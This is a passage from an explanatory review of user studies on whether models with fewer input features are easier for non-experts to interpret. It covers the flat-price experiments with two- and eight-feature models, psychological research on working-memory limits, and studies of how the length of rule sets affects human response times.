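# Does using fewer input features make a model's decisions easier for non-experts to interpret? Evidence from user studies

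## What "fewer features" means and how interpretability is tested on people

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. A model computes an output, such as the price of a flat, from features, which are quantities that describe the case. Some features, such as floor area, come straight from the data. Others form inside a neural network during training, such as one that detects a red eye in photographs of birds. Many designers of interpretable models build sparse models, in which each decision depends on only a few of the available features. They assume that people, including non-experts with no training in machine learning, will understand a decision more easily when it depends on fewer features.

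A small invented example shows why a model with fewer features can seem easier to interpret. Suppose a model prices a flat by counting $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracting $200,000. A flat with one bathroom and 700 square feet comes out at $800,000, and anyone can check the sum. A larger model might also include the number of bedrooms, the total number of rooms, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school, each with its own multiplier. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used these eight features to compare how people handled a two-feature and an eight-feature model. The longer sum still needs only multiplication and addition, but few people would do it in their heads, and it is harder to see quickly what made the flat expensive.

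Whether people do better with fewer features depends on what counts as a feature and what they are asked to do.

### What there is to count

The number of features a model uses can differ from the number its explanation shows. In the flat-price experiments, all participants saw all eight values for every flat, including those whose model ignored six of them. "Fewer features" there meant a shorter calculation, but no less to read about the flat. In other cases, a model computes with hundreds of features and its explanation lists only the five with the most influence, so the reader has little to read but sees only part of the calculation.

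Image classifiers, which sort photographs into classes such as bird species, have two further counts, the number of features per class and the total number of features. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that typically keeps 50 of the 2,048 features in a standard network and assigns five of those 50 to each of 200 bird species. A feature therefore serves 20 species on average, so it can hardly be a detector for just one. A person has to understand five features to follow a single classification, but all 50 to know how the classifier works in general.

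Other models decide by rules, and their size is naturally measured by counting conditions. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used decision sets, which are lists of if-then lines that a reader scans for the one that applies. In one line, about the food preferences of imaginary aliens, the recommendation is dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. Such a list can grow by adding lines or by adding terms to each line. Naming a recurring combination of conditions shortens every line that uses the name, but gives the reader a new definition to learn. Explanation size is the general term for counts of features, conditions, rules or concepts, and one explanation can be smaller than another on one count but larger on a different one.

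### What people have to do

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as something that can't be measured directly. Experimenters can vary the number of features and whether people see the model's formula (a clear model) or not (a black-box model), then record what people are able to do.

One common task is forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output for a given case. If the model's output for the flat above is $800,000 and a participant guesses $750,000, the simulation error is $50,000. A small error suggests that the participant understands how the model works, but if they can see the whole formula, they may only have done the arithmetic. Lage and colleagues added two related tasks. In verification, participants check whether a proposed output agrees with the explanation. In the counterfactual task, they are told that one input has changed and decide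 whether this alters the correctness of the recommendation.

Detecting an error means comparing the model's output with the world, whereas verification means comparing it with the model's own rule. A model can follow its rule perfectly and still give a flat a wildly wrong price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested error detection with unusual flats that had more bathrooms than bedrooms and that the model priced much too high. Participants saw the model's price and then gave their own estimate, and the gap between the two showed how far they had corrected the mistake. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than the participants, so the researchers treated a smaller gap as better. Whether a large gap is good therefore depends on the case, which is easy to forget when a study reports that people "trusted" one model more than another.

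Researchers also record time and opinion. Lage and colleagues measured how many seconds participants took to submit an answer. Before revealing whether the answer was right, they asked how easy the explanation was to use, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). In the flat-price experiments, participants rated their confidence in the model and in their own estimates. These ratings measure impressions. A person can like a short explanation and predict the model well from it, yet miss the model's mistakes and make no better decisions, so each of these four outcomes needs its own evidence.

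Most of these tests are proxy tasks, artificial exercises that stand in for the decisions people would really make with the model. The aliens are an extreme case, which Lage and colleagues invented, with a supposedly different alien for every question, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. This cleanly measures how people use an explanation, but it also removes the knowledge that a doctor or a flat-buyer would use to notice that something was wrong. Researchers disagree about how far success on such tasks carries over to real decisions.

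### Seven, five or four

Designers who choose a specific small number of features often cite psychology to justify it. Norrenbrock and colleagues use explanations of up to five features, citing Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) for the claim that people can consider seven aspects at once, give or take two, which makes five the low end of the range. Lage and colleagues also take Miller's work as a reason to expect some limit, but add that experiments with actual explanations are needed to determine how sparse an explanation should be.

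George Miller, a psychologist then at Harvard, reviewed several different kinds of experiment. In studies of absolute judgment, a listener heard a single tone and said which of a known set it was. Listeners never confused two or three tones, often went wrong with five or more, and made many mistakes with fourteen. Miller expressed the limit in bits, where each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities a person can tell apart. For pitch, the limit was about 2.5 bits, or roughly six tones. Across loudness, saltiness, the size of squares and the other single qualities for which he had data, the average was about 6.5 categories, with a range from 3 to 15.

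That limit concerns telling apart the values of one quality and has no direct bearing on how many qualities a person can take into account. In the evidence Miller gathered on that second point, listeners who judged tones on six qualities together, including pitch, loudness and duration, could identify about 150 different classes without error. Each added quality raised the total but made judgments of any single quality less precise. For a model's user, this would suggest a trade-off between breadth and precision, with no sharp cut-off at seven.

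The seven that most people think of comes from tests of immediate memory, in which participants repeated a list read aloud at one item a second. They managed about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits or five unrelated one-syllable words. A word carries far more information than a digit, so a fixed capacity in bits would have allowed only two or three words. Miller concluded that memory holds a limited number of chunks, familiar units that a person treats as one thing, and that people can fit more into each chunk by regrouping. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, trained himself to rename groups of binary digits until he could repeat about 40 digits in a row. Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to see the limits on judgment, attention and memory as one process, and suspected that the recurring seven was a coincidence. Cowan, Morey and Chen explain in *The Legend of the Magical Number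 Seven* that Miller had an hour-long talk to fill with two unconnected lines of research, and used the number as their common theme.

Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that seven is too high as a measure of what memory holds unaided, because people silently rehearse and group the digits as they hear them. When experimenters prevent this, for instance by making participants say one word repeatedly, the limit is three to five chunks, about four on average. However, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, still treat the choice between a four-unit and a seven-unit model as an open debate.

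Five is at the bottom of Miller's range and the top of Cowan's, and neither range gives a reason to choose five in particular. A feature is also not the same as a chunk. Cowan excludes experiments with nonsense words because a listener may store each unfamiliar word as several pieces. Similarly, a non-expert could need several chunks to remember a learned image feature they have no name for, but might combine bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms into one chunk, the idea of a family flat.

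Other research measures how many variables people can relate to one another, which is closer to what the reader of an explanation does. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked 30 academics to interpret bar graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Each added variable changes how the earlier ones combine, so people can't work through the variables one at a time. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), some participants made remarks at the four-way stage such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, participants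 did no better than chance.

This is probably the best psychological argument for small explanations, but it applies to features that interact. The features in the pricing formula at the start of this section don't interact, so a reader can work out what the bathrooms contribute, note it, and go on to the floor area. *Planning Following Stroke*, a study that applies Halford's theory, calls this segmentation, which means splitting a task into parts and processing them in succession. Norrenbrock and colleagues' bird classifier also has no interactions, because the score for a species is the sum of its five features. So a reader who can follow eight features that add up could still fail to follow five that interact.

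The same theory also allows for chunking, which combines several variables into one but hides how each affects the result. For example, a speedometer combines distance and time into speed, but a driver who looks only at the dial cannot tell how a change in either would affect the speed. A short explanation based on broad summary features may have the same drawback.

### Explanations that stay in view

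Memory limits matter most when people can no longer see the material, and an explanation on a screen normally stays visible. Cowan excludes from his evidence any procedure in which the display stays visible during recall, because participants can then empty their memory and refill it.

People who can look back at information tend to hold little of it in memory. Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021), in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, had 24 participants copy arrangements of eight objects in virtual reality and tracked when they looked back at the original. When the original was directly beside the workspace, participants relied on a single piece of information in 60% of cases, remembering which object to fetch and then looking again to see where it went. Even when they had to turn 135 degrees to look back, they most often remembered only two pieces. A person with an eight-line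 price formula on the screen presumably does the same, reading and using one line before returning for the next. If so, a longer explanation takes more time and patience but does not exceed their working memory.

This depends on how the explanation is presented, though. *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability* (Hoogerbrugge, Strauch and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied more on memory when they had to wait before they could look. The memory limit would therefore apply again, to some extent, if the explanation were behind a slow-loading link or on a page that participants leave before they answer.

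Keeping features visible also does little to help people relate them to each other. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people very simple bar graphs for 15 seconds. Most had only four values, and each showed something improbable, such as a child who gets shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. In the less helpful arrangements, between 44% and 58% of viewers missed it. Memory played some part, because the graph was gone when they answered, but something that odd is hard to forget once noticed. Boger and Franconeri attribute the misses to the number of possible comparisons. Four values make six pairs and eight values make 28, so the number of relations a reader might check grows much faster than the number of features.

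### Why a fair comparison is hard

Boger and Franconeri also drew a second version of each graph, with the bars that revealed the oddity side by side. The number of values stayed the same, but the share of viewers who missed the oddity fell from 58% to 32% for a graph about phone batteries, and from 44% to zero for the four-value graph of the children. If layout alone can have this effect, an experimenter who compares a short explanation with a long one and also lays them out differently cannot tell whether length or layout produced the result.

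Changing the number of features tends to change more than the layout. A model that loses informative features usually predicts less accurately, and participants who see its mistakes may stop following it for that reason alone. Its outputs can also become easier to guess. A model that used only the number of bathrooms would produce just a handful of different prices, which people would soon memorize. The remaining features may also be more familiar, as when the designer keeps floor area and drops days on the market. Comparisons between whole methods, such as decision trees and tables, combine all these differences, and Lage and colleagues point out that such studies rarely identify which property of an explanation matters.

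The flat-price experiments are a good example of how to control for other differences. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed everyone the same flats with the same eight values. Their two models were almost equally accurate and, after rounding, produced identical prices for every flat in the experiment. They also tested each number of features in both clear and black-box versions, which separates the effect of a shorter formula from the effect of seeing a formula at all. However, they could not separate the number of features from the amount of arithmetic, because in the clear versions six more features add six multipliers to the screen and make the sum longer.

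To control their comparisons, Lage and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, with parallel logic throughout, and varied length, new concepts and repetition in separate experiments. Halford and colleagues kept the amount of text and the number of bars as constant as they could between the levels they compared.

This kind of control is difficult with image classifiers. In Norrenbrock and colleagues' method, the designer sets only the number of features per class. An optimization procedure assigns features to classes, and further training adapts the features to that assignment. A version with ten features per class would therefore have different features, and probably a different accuracy. An experimenter could hold the model fixed by displaying only five of a ten-feature classifier's features, but the shorter explanation would leave out half of what went into the decision.

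## Predicting flat prices from two or eight features

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments on flat prices with 3,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. They pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people who saw a short formula to predict the model's output more accurately and to follow the model more closely when it was right. People did predict the output more accurately, but they did not follow the model more closely. In three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's biggest mistakes.

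### Two models that give the same prices

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model with two features or one with eight, and to a clear version that showed the model's formula or a black-box version that hid it. Comparing these four groups also shows whether the effect of the number of features depends on seeing the formula. In the first two experiments, a fifth group worked without a model.

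Everyone saw the same eight facts about a flat. For the four model groups, the screen also showed arrows from the facts the model used to a box labelled as the model. Someone in the black-box two-feature group therefore knew that the model did not use the number of bedrooms, but not how much it added to the price for a bathroom. Participants in the four model groups had to state correctly how many features their model used before they could start.

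Both models were linear regressions, the same kind of sum as the invented pricing formula in the previous section. The researchers fitted the two-feature model to sales from 2013 to 2015, using number of bathrooms and floor area, the two features that best predict price. For the eight-feature model, they kept the first model's constant and two multipliers, then fitted multipliers for the other six features. Each model explains 82% of the variation in prices. To make the displayed prices identical, the researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary flats for which the rounded predictions matched.

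One of the test flats had one bedroom, one bathroom and 925 square feet, and sold for $925,000. The table shows how each model calculates its predicted price. The instructions to participants gave the constant and the multipliers for bathrooms and floor area. The other six multipliers can be calculated from the flats and model prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list.

| Feature | Value | Multiplier | Effect on price |
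|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | $350,000 | +$350,000 |
| Floor area (square feet) | 925 | $1,000 | +$925,000 |
| Constant | | | −$260,000 |
| **Two-feature price** | | | **$1,015,000** |
| Bedrooms | 1 | $90,000 | +$90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | −$25,000 | −$75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | −$200 | −$16,000 |
| Maintenance fee (dollars) | 954 | −$110 | −$104,940 |
| Distance from subway (miles) | 0.173 | $100,000 | +$17,300 |
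| Distance from school (miles) | 0.312 | $100,000 | +$31,200 |
| **Eight-feature price** | | | **$957,560** |

With two features, the reader multiplies 925 by 1,000, adds 350,000 and subtracts 260,000, which many people can do in their heads. The eight-feature formula adds six products, three of them negative and some awkward to calculate, such as 954 times 110. In this formula, more rooms lower the predicted price because the multiplier for rooms corrects for their overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that some participants took this for a mistake. The predicted price also rises with distance from the subway, which few people looking for a flat would expect.

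The extra work doesn't change the answer. Both results round to $1.0 million, and the six extra features change the price by at most about $75,000 on each of the ten ordinary test flats. Since the rounded prices are always the same, a participant with the eight-feature formula could have skipped six of its lines and still reached the displayed price, but nothing on the screen indicated this.

### Three gaps between four prices

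In the first experiment, participants began with ten training flats. For each, they saw the model's price, gave their own estimate and then learned what the flat had sold for, so even the black-box groups had ten examples of how their model behaved. For each of the twelve test flats that followed, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the selling price.

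Let *m* be the model's price, *g* the participant's guess at the model's price, *e* the participant's own estimate of the selling price, and *a* the actual selling price. The three measures are absolute differences, which ignore whether a number is too high or too low:

- Simulation error = |*m* − *g*|
- Deviation from the model = |*m* − *e*|
- Error of the participant's own estimate = |*a* − *e*|

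The model priced the flat in the table at $1.0 million. A participant who guessed that the model would predict $900,000, and then estimated the actual price at $950,000, would have a simulation error of $100,000, a deviation of $50,000 and an estimate error of $25,000. The model's own error was $75,000, which is smaller than this participant's simulation error but larger than their estimate error.

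### Predicting the model, following it and pricing the flat

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. The averages for the ten ordinary test flats were as follows.

| Group | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
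| Black-box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black-box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

Using two features instead of eight cut the simulation error by $129,000 when people could see the formula, but by only $33,000 when they couldn't. Seeing the formula cut the error by $74,000 when it had two features. When it had eight, people who saw it had an error $22,000 higher than people who had only the training flats to go by. The effect of each factor therefore depends on the other, and most of the benefit went to people who saw the two-feature formula.

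The statistics support this reading. An F value compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, so a larger value means a clearer difference. For simulation error, it was 119.5 for the number of features, 12.6 for transparency (whether people could see the formula) and 41.5 for the combination of the two. Chance alone would produce values this large less than once in a thousand experiments (p < 0.001). The pre-registered comparison of the clear two-feature group with the other three was also statistically significant (t = −12.06, p < 0.001).

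Even the best group was far from exact. Someone who did the two-feature sum correctly for all ten flats would have missed the displayed prices by about $27,000 on average because of rounding. The group's actual average error was $132,000, so many participants must have estimated roughly or made mistakes. Participants received a fixed $2.50 however well they did, so they had little reason to work through eight lines of arithmetic. The large error with the long formula may therefore reflect unwillingness as much as inability. The distinction could matter less to a designer than it seems, since real users may be no more willing to do the arithmetic.

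People understood the short formula better, but this did not lead them to follow the model more closely. The researchers had predicted that the clear two-feature group would deviate less from the model than the black-box eight-feature group. The two deviations were $155,000 and $151,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The researchers had planned the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit. Overall, the number of features had no detectable effect on deviation (p = 0.14). Transparency had a small, unwelcome effect, with people who saw a formula deviating about $12,000 more from the model (p = 0.016).

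Having a model reduced the average error in people's own estimates from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000. The way the model was presented changed the error by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average flat's price. The model itself was off by only about $180,000 on these flats, so participants in every group would have done better to copy its price than to adjust it.

The clear eight-feature group had the worst results on all three measures. Its estimate errors were significantly larger than those of the other model groups (p = 0.007), although the researchers chose this comparison after looking at the data. This gives some reason to prefer a short formula to a long one if people will see the formula, but there is no sign that the short formula led to better estimates than a black box.

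Participants who saw the clear two-feature model reported more confidence in its prices than those who saw the black-box eight-feature model, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (p < 0.001).

The second experiment checked whether New York's prices had confused people who were used to cheaper homes. The researchers divided the selling prices and maintenance fees by ten, to match typical American prices, and repeated the procedure with 750 new participants. In the clear-model groups, the simulation error was $12,000 with two features and $26,000 with eight. In the black-box groups, it was $20,000 with two and $22,000 with eight. The pattern matched the first experiment, including the strong combined effect (F = 43.1, p < 0.001). The short formula again showed no benefit for deviation (p = 0.63). Among the groups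 with a model, the clear eight-feature group again made the worst estimates, which were off by $26,000, compared with $22,000 for the clear two-feature group. People without a model were off by $31,000. The difference in stated confidence did not reappear (p = 0.30), so it was probably slight to begin with.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the flat's size. This works for ordinary flats, where larger flats have more bathrooms, but it produces absurd prices for small flats with many bathrooms. The eight-feature model also includes the number of bedrooms, but it adds the effects of bedrooms and bathrooms separately, so it cannot account for a third bathroom adding little value to a one-bedroom flat.

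The researchers used this flaw to test error detection, and ended the first three experiments with two unusual flats. One was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000 and the eight-feature model at $1,099,550. Even after rounding, the two groups saw different prices for this flat. The other flat was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The models priced it at $1,516,000 and $1,475,960, which both rounded to $1.5 million, so everyone saw the same price. Bathrooms alone contribute $1,050,000 to that figure. Both flats came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

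The pre-registered hypothesis was only that the groups would differ, but the researchers privately expected the clear groups to do better, since the flaw was on their screens. The opposite happened. For the three-bathroom flat, average estimates in the first experiment were:

- $1.48 million with the clear two-feature model
- $1.38 million with the clear eight-feature model
- $1.36 million with the black-box two-feature model
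- $1.25 million with the black-box eight-feature model

People who saw a formula stayed significantly closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003). The second experiment used prices divided by ten. The averages, in the same order, were $146,000, $136,000, $132,000 and $122,000, against a model price of $150,000. Transparency had a stronger effect in this experiment (p < 0.001).

The number of features seems to matter here too, with weak evidence that people are worse at correcting the model's errors when it uses fewer. In the first experiment, the two-feature groups' average estimates were $100,000 to $110,000 closer to the model's inflated price than those of the matching eight-feature groups. The formal test used each person's absolute distance from the model's price, so it treated estimates above and below that price alike. On that measure, the effect was unclear in the first experiment (p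 = 0.29) and borderline in the second (p = 0.045). There was no evidence that using fewer features helped people correct errors.

That is surprising, because people with the two-feature model had an extra reason to overrule it. They could see that the flat had only one bedroom, and they knew that the model did not use the number of bedrooms. Decision researchers call this the broken leg problem, after an anecdote about a model that predicts cinema attendance very well but should be ignored for a person known to have just broken a leg. On average, participants made little use of what they knew about the bedrooms.

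For the real two-bathroom flat, deviation did not differ significantly between the clear and black-box groups in either experiment, but people who saw a formula estimated the flat's selling price less accurately in both (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). People without a model estimated it more accurately than those with one, the reverse of the result for ordinary flats.

### Estimating before the model appears

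Deviation has a weakness as a measure of how far people follow a model. A participant whose estimate is close to the model's price may have changed their mind after seeing it, or may have agreed with it from the start. The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, used a measure that tells these apart, called weight of advice. Participants estimated each price before seeing the model's (*e*₁) and again afterwards (*e*₂):

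Weight of advice = |*e*₂ − *e*₁| / |*m* − *e*₁|

If a person first estimates $800,000, sees a model price of $1.2 million and changes their estimate to $1.0 million, they have moved halfway to the model's price, so the weight is 0.5. Adopting the model's price gives a weight of 1.

Participants made initial estimates for all twelve flats before they heard about any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose this order after a pilot in which people saw the model after each initial estimate and then went on to the next flat. The clear two-feature group soon began to make initial estimates close to the model's price before seeing it, apparently because they had learned the multipliers and were applying them on their own. This spoiled the measurement, but it may be an advantage of short formulas that people can use them without the model.

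In the main experiment, participants gave the model's advice an average weight of 0.64 in both clear groups, 0.55 in the black-box two-feature group and 0.60 in the black-box eight-feature group. The predicted advantage of the clear two-feature model over the black-box eight-feature model was again not significant (p = 0.21). In the full analysis, people gave more weight to a model whose formula they could see (p = 0.001), but the number of features made no clear difference (p = 0.15). Seeing the formula slightly increased people's reliance on the model in this experiment and slightly reduced it in the first, so the effect of transparency on ordinary flats probably depends on the procedure. A fifth group, which saw the black-box eight-feature screen with the model relabelled as a human expert, gave the advice a weight of 0.61, about the same as the group that believed it came from a model.

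The more important result came from the unusual flats, where people with clear models were now no worse at correcting the inflated prices than people with black boxes (p = 0.34 for the two-bathroom flat and 0.85 for the three-bathroom flat). The number of features did affect deviation on the three-bathroom flat (p = 0.001), but the analysis of variance does not show the direction of the effect, and the researchers did not pursue it.

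### Too much on the screen

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes to explain why seeing a formula made people worse at noticing that its answer was wrong, and why this effect disappeared in the third experiment.

One possible explanation is information overload, by which the researchers mean competition for visual attention, not the limits of working memory. A clear model displays multipliers and intermediate sums, and people who attend to these may overlook that a one-bedroom flat has three bathrooms. On this account, a formula can distract people even if they have no trouble remembering or calculating anything. In the third experiment, people looked at each flat and priced it before they saw any formula, so they had a better chance to notice the oddity.

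The other is anchoring, the tendency of a visible number to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their own guess at the model's price still on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model could work out that it would predict about $1.5 million, so the number they saw was high. People with black-box models guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout, and this mistaken assumption may have protected them from the model's error. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the participant's own initial estimate, which the model hadn't influenced.

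The fourth experiment tested this explanation with 800 new participants. The researchers removed the anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's price. They used only the two-feature model, in clear and black-box versions. The two unusual flats were the three-bathroom flat from before, which the model priced at $1.5 million, and an even stranger one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which it priced at $1.1 million. Half the participants in each version saw a red warning above these flats. The warning pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked participants to take it into account.

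| Average estimate | Clear, no warning | Black-box, no warning | Clear, warning | Black-box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the formula stayed $110,000 closer to the inflated price on both flats than people who did not (p < 0.001 for each). Transparency again made people worse at correcting the price, even without the anchor, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. With a warning, both groups corrected the price more, and the difference between them was no longer significant (p = 0.996 for the larger flat and 0.10 for the smaller).

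This supports the overload account, but less firmly than it first appears. The researchers tested the gap between clear and black-box models separately with and without the warning, and a significant gap in only one case does not establish that the warning changed it. The gap's disappearance for the 726-square-foot flat is still persuasive. For the 350-square-foot flat, the gap fell by about half, from $110,000 to $50,000, and what remained could well be a weaker version of the same penalty.

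The warning would also have helped if something other than overload were the cause. Perhaps people noticed the three bathrooms but accepted the price because they could see that the formula added $350,000 for each, and a message asking them to reconsider the layout would correct that too. Eye tracking or interviews could distinguish people who missed the problem from people who saw it and deferred to the formula, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiments included neither.

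The results for the number of features also fit this account poorly. If extra numbers on the screen make oddities harder to notice, eight multipliers should have a stronger effect than two. In the first two experiments, however, the clear eight-feature group's average estimate for the three-bathroom flat was further from the inflated price than the clear two-feature group's. Anchoring could explain this, since the people with the short formula were the best at working out the inflated price. The fourth experiment removed the anchor, but it also dropped the eight-feature model because the number of features had shown no strong effect on error correction. It therefore can't show whether, without the anchor, oddities are harder to notice with a long formula than with a short one.

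Based on these experiments, the researchers suggest that a system could warn users about unusual cases, ask for their own estimate before showing the model's, or hide the formula until they request it. The fourth experiment directly supports the warning, at least when it names the exact problem. A real system would have to find the unusual cases by itself, and would sometimes miss them. The third experiment gives some support for asking for estimates first, but it differed from the earlier ones in several ways at once. None of the experiments tested hiding the formula until users request it.

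### How far the results extend

The experiments cover one task, one kind of model and one kind of error. Only the three-bathroom flat allows a comparison of error correction across all four groups at the same displayed price, and the reason its price was wrong is obvious to anyone who has lived in a flat. If an error is subtle, or users know little about the subject, the black-box groups might lose their advantage because nobody would notice anything odd, and a visible formula might be the only clue. The researchers found the bathroom flaw by looking at the multipliers, and used it to design the unusual flats. So a formula can help someone searching for a model's weaknesses even if it distracts someone pricing one flat after another.

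The choice of features may have mattered as well as the number. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that bathrooms and floor area may seem an odd pair, and that people might have been more willing to accept a model that used bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants also didn't know that the other six features would add almost nothing to accuracy, and may have thought it was a mistake to leave them out. Either concern could have made people follow the two-feature model less closely and hidden a benefit of using fewer features.

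Holding accuracy constant made the comparison fair, but it also removed the main drawback of using fewer features, which is lost accuracy. That loss can be large in tasks such as image recognition, where large networks tend to outperform simple models. On ordinary flats, having a model improved people's estimates by nearly $100,000, far more than any change in presentation did. In a similar task, even a modest loss of accuracy could outweigh any benefit of a shorter formula.

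Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers can check the tests and run the missing one on whether the warning narrowed the gap. But more analysis cannot show how people would do with three to seven features, because the study tested only two and eight. In the simulation results, two features were much easier to follow than eight when the formula was visible. The difficulty might grow a little with each added feature or jump at some point, and a limit of five could fall on either side of such a jump.

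## Longer rules and more calculation steps

The flat-price formula was harder to follow with eight features than with two, but it also required six more multiplications. Rules need no arithmetic, so experiments with them can show whether length alone makes an explanation harder to follow. In the main experiments of this kind, people spent more time on longer rules but made few extra mistakes. A newly defined term slowed them more than an extra line did. Researchers have also compared rules with formulas by counting the steps needed to reach an answer.

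### Four versions of a small rule set

Here is an invented decision set (a list of if-then rules) for choosing lunch:

- If it is raining and it is the weekend, have soup.
- If it is dry and it is the weekend, have salad.

This set has two lines and uses two features, the rain and the day. Adding two lines for weekdays, with toast when it rains and fruit when it is dry, would double its length without adding a feature.

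Suppose instead that the designer wants soup on cold weekends as well as rainy ones. One way is to add conditions to the original lines:

- If it is raining or cold, and it is the weekend, have soup.
- If it is dry and warm, and it is the weekend, have salad.

The other way is to define an intermediate concept, a new term that stands for a combination of conditions:

- If it is raining or cold, the weather is gloomy.
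- If the weather is gloomy and it is the weekend, have soup.
- If the weather is not gloomy and it is the weekend, have salad.

| Version | Features | Lines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weekday lines added | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Conditions added | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| "Gloomy" defined | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The version with added conditions and the version with "gloomy" use the same three features and give the same advice in every case, but they require different steps from the reader. On a cold, dry Saturday, the reader of the version with added conditions gets to soup within a single line. The reader of the other version has to look up what "gloomy" means, check the weather and go back to the rule. The definition might save effort in a set with twenty rules about gloomy weather, since the reader would work out only once whether it was gloomy. Counting features can't show which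 version is easier, so finding out requires a user study.

### Meals and medicines for aliens

Two overlapping teams from Harvard and Google ran such tests. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a first round with one task, and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a second with three. Both rounds used imaginary aliens in two settings. In the food setting, the rules linked circumstances such as snow or the weekend to the foods an alien would like. In the medical setting, they linked symptoms such as a sore throat to drugs. The logic was the same in both settings, so the researchers could see whether the higher stakes of the medical one changed the results. An on-screen dictionary listed what belonged to each category, such as bagels, rice and pasta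 under grains.

The researchers varied three kinds of complexity, each in a separate experiment:

- **Explanation size.** The rules had between two and ten lines, and the recommendation in each line had two or five terms. "Vegetables and candy or spices", for example, has three terms.
- **Intermediate concepts.** The rules contained between one and five concepts. In the explicit version, a separate line defined each concept and the other lines used its name. In the implicit version, the full combination of conditions appeared wherever it was needed.
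- **Repeated terms.** The conditions that were true of the alien appeared up to five times across the rules.

The researchers lengthened the recommendations because people could skim the conditions for relevant words but had to read a recommendation in full. In the second round, every question gave three facts about the alien, and participants needed all three to find the answer. Because the number of facts stayed the same however long the rules became, any difference in difficulty came from how the rules were written.

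Participants in the first round only checked recommendations against the rules (verification). Those in the second also did forward simulation and the counterfactual task.

The researchers recruited 600 participants for the first round and 900 for the second through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 452 in the first round and 367 in the second. Most of the remaining second-round participants were under 50, lived in the United States or Canada and had a bachelor's degree. They were not machine learning experts, but all had shown that they could work with logical rules. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were hard for lay people because they had designed them for expert users. The results probably provide little evidence about the people who failed the practice questions, who made up more than half of the second-round recruits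 and might have struggled most with a long rule set.

### Seconds per line and seconds per concept

The table shows how much each change added to the average response time, in seconds. The researchers estimated these figures from correct answers only.

| Change | First round, food | First round, medical | Second round, food | Second round, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
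| One more term per recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In all four columns, one more concept added more time than one more line. In the second round, the effect of concepts was statistically significant in both settings, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one of the two settings, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers of decision sets should worry most about new concepts, then about size, and least about repetition. Designers had often done the opposite by trying to reduce the overlap between rules.

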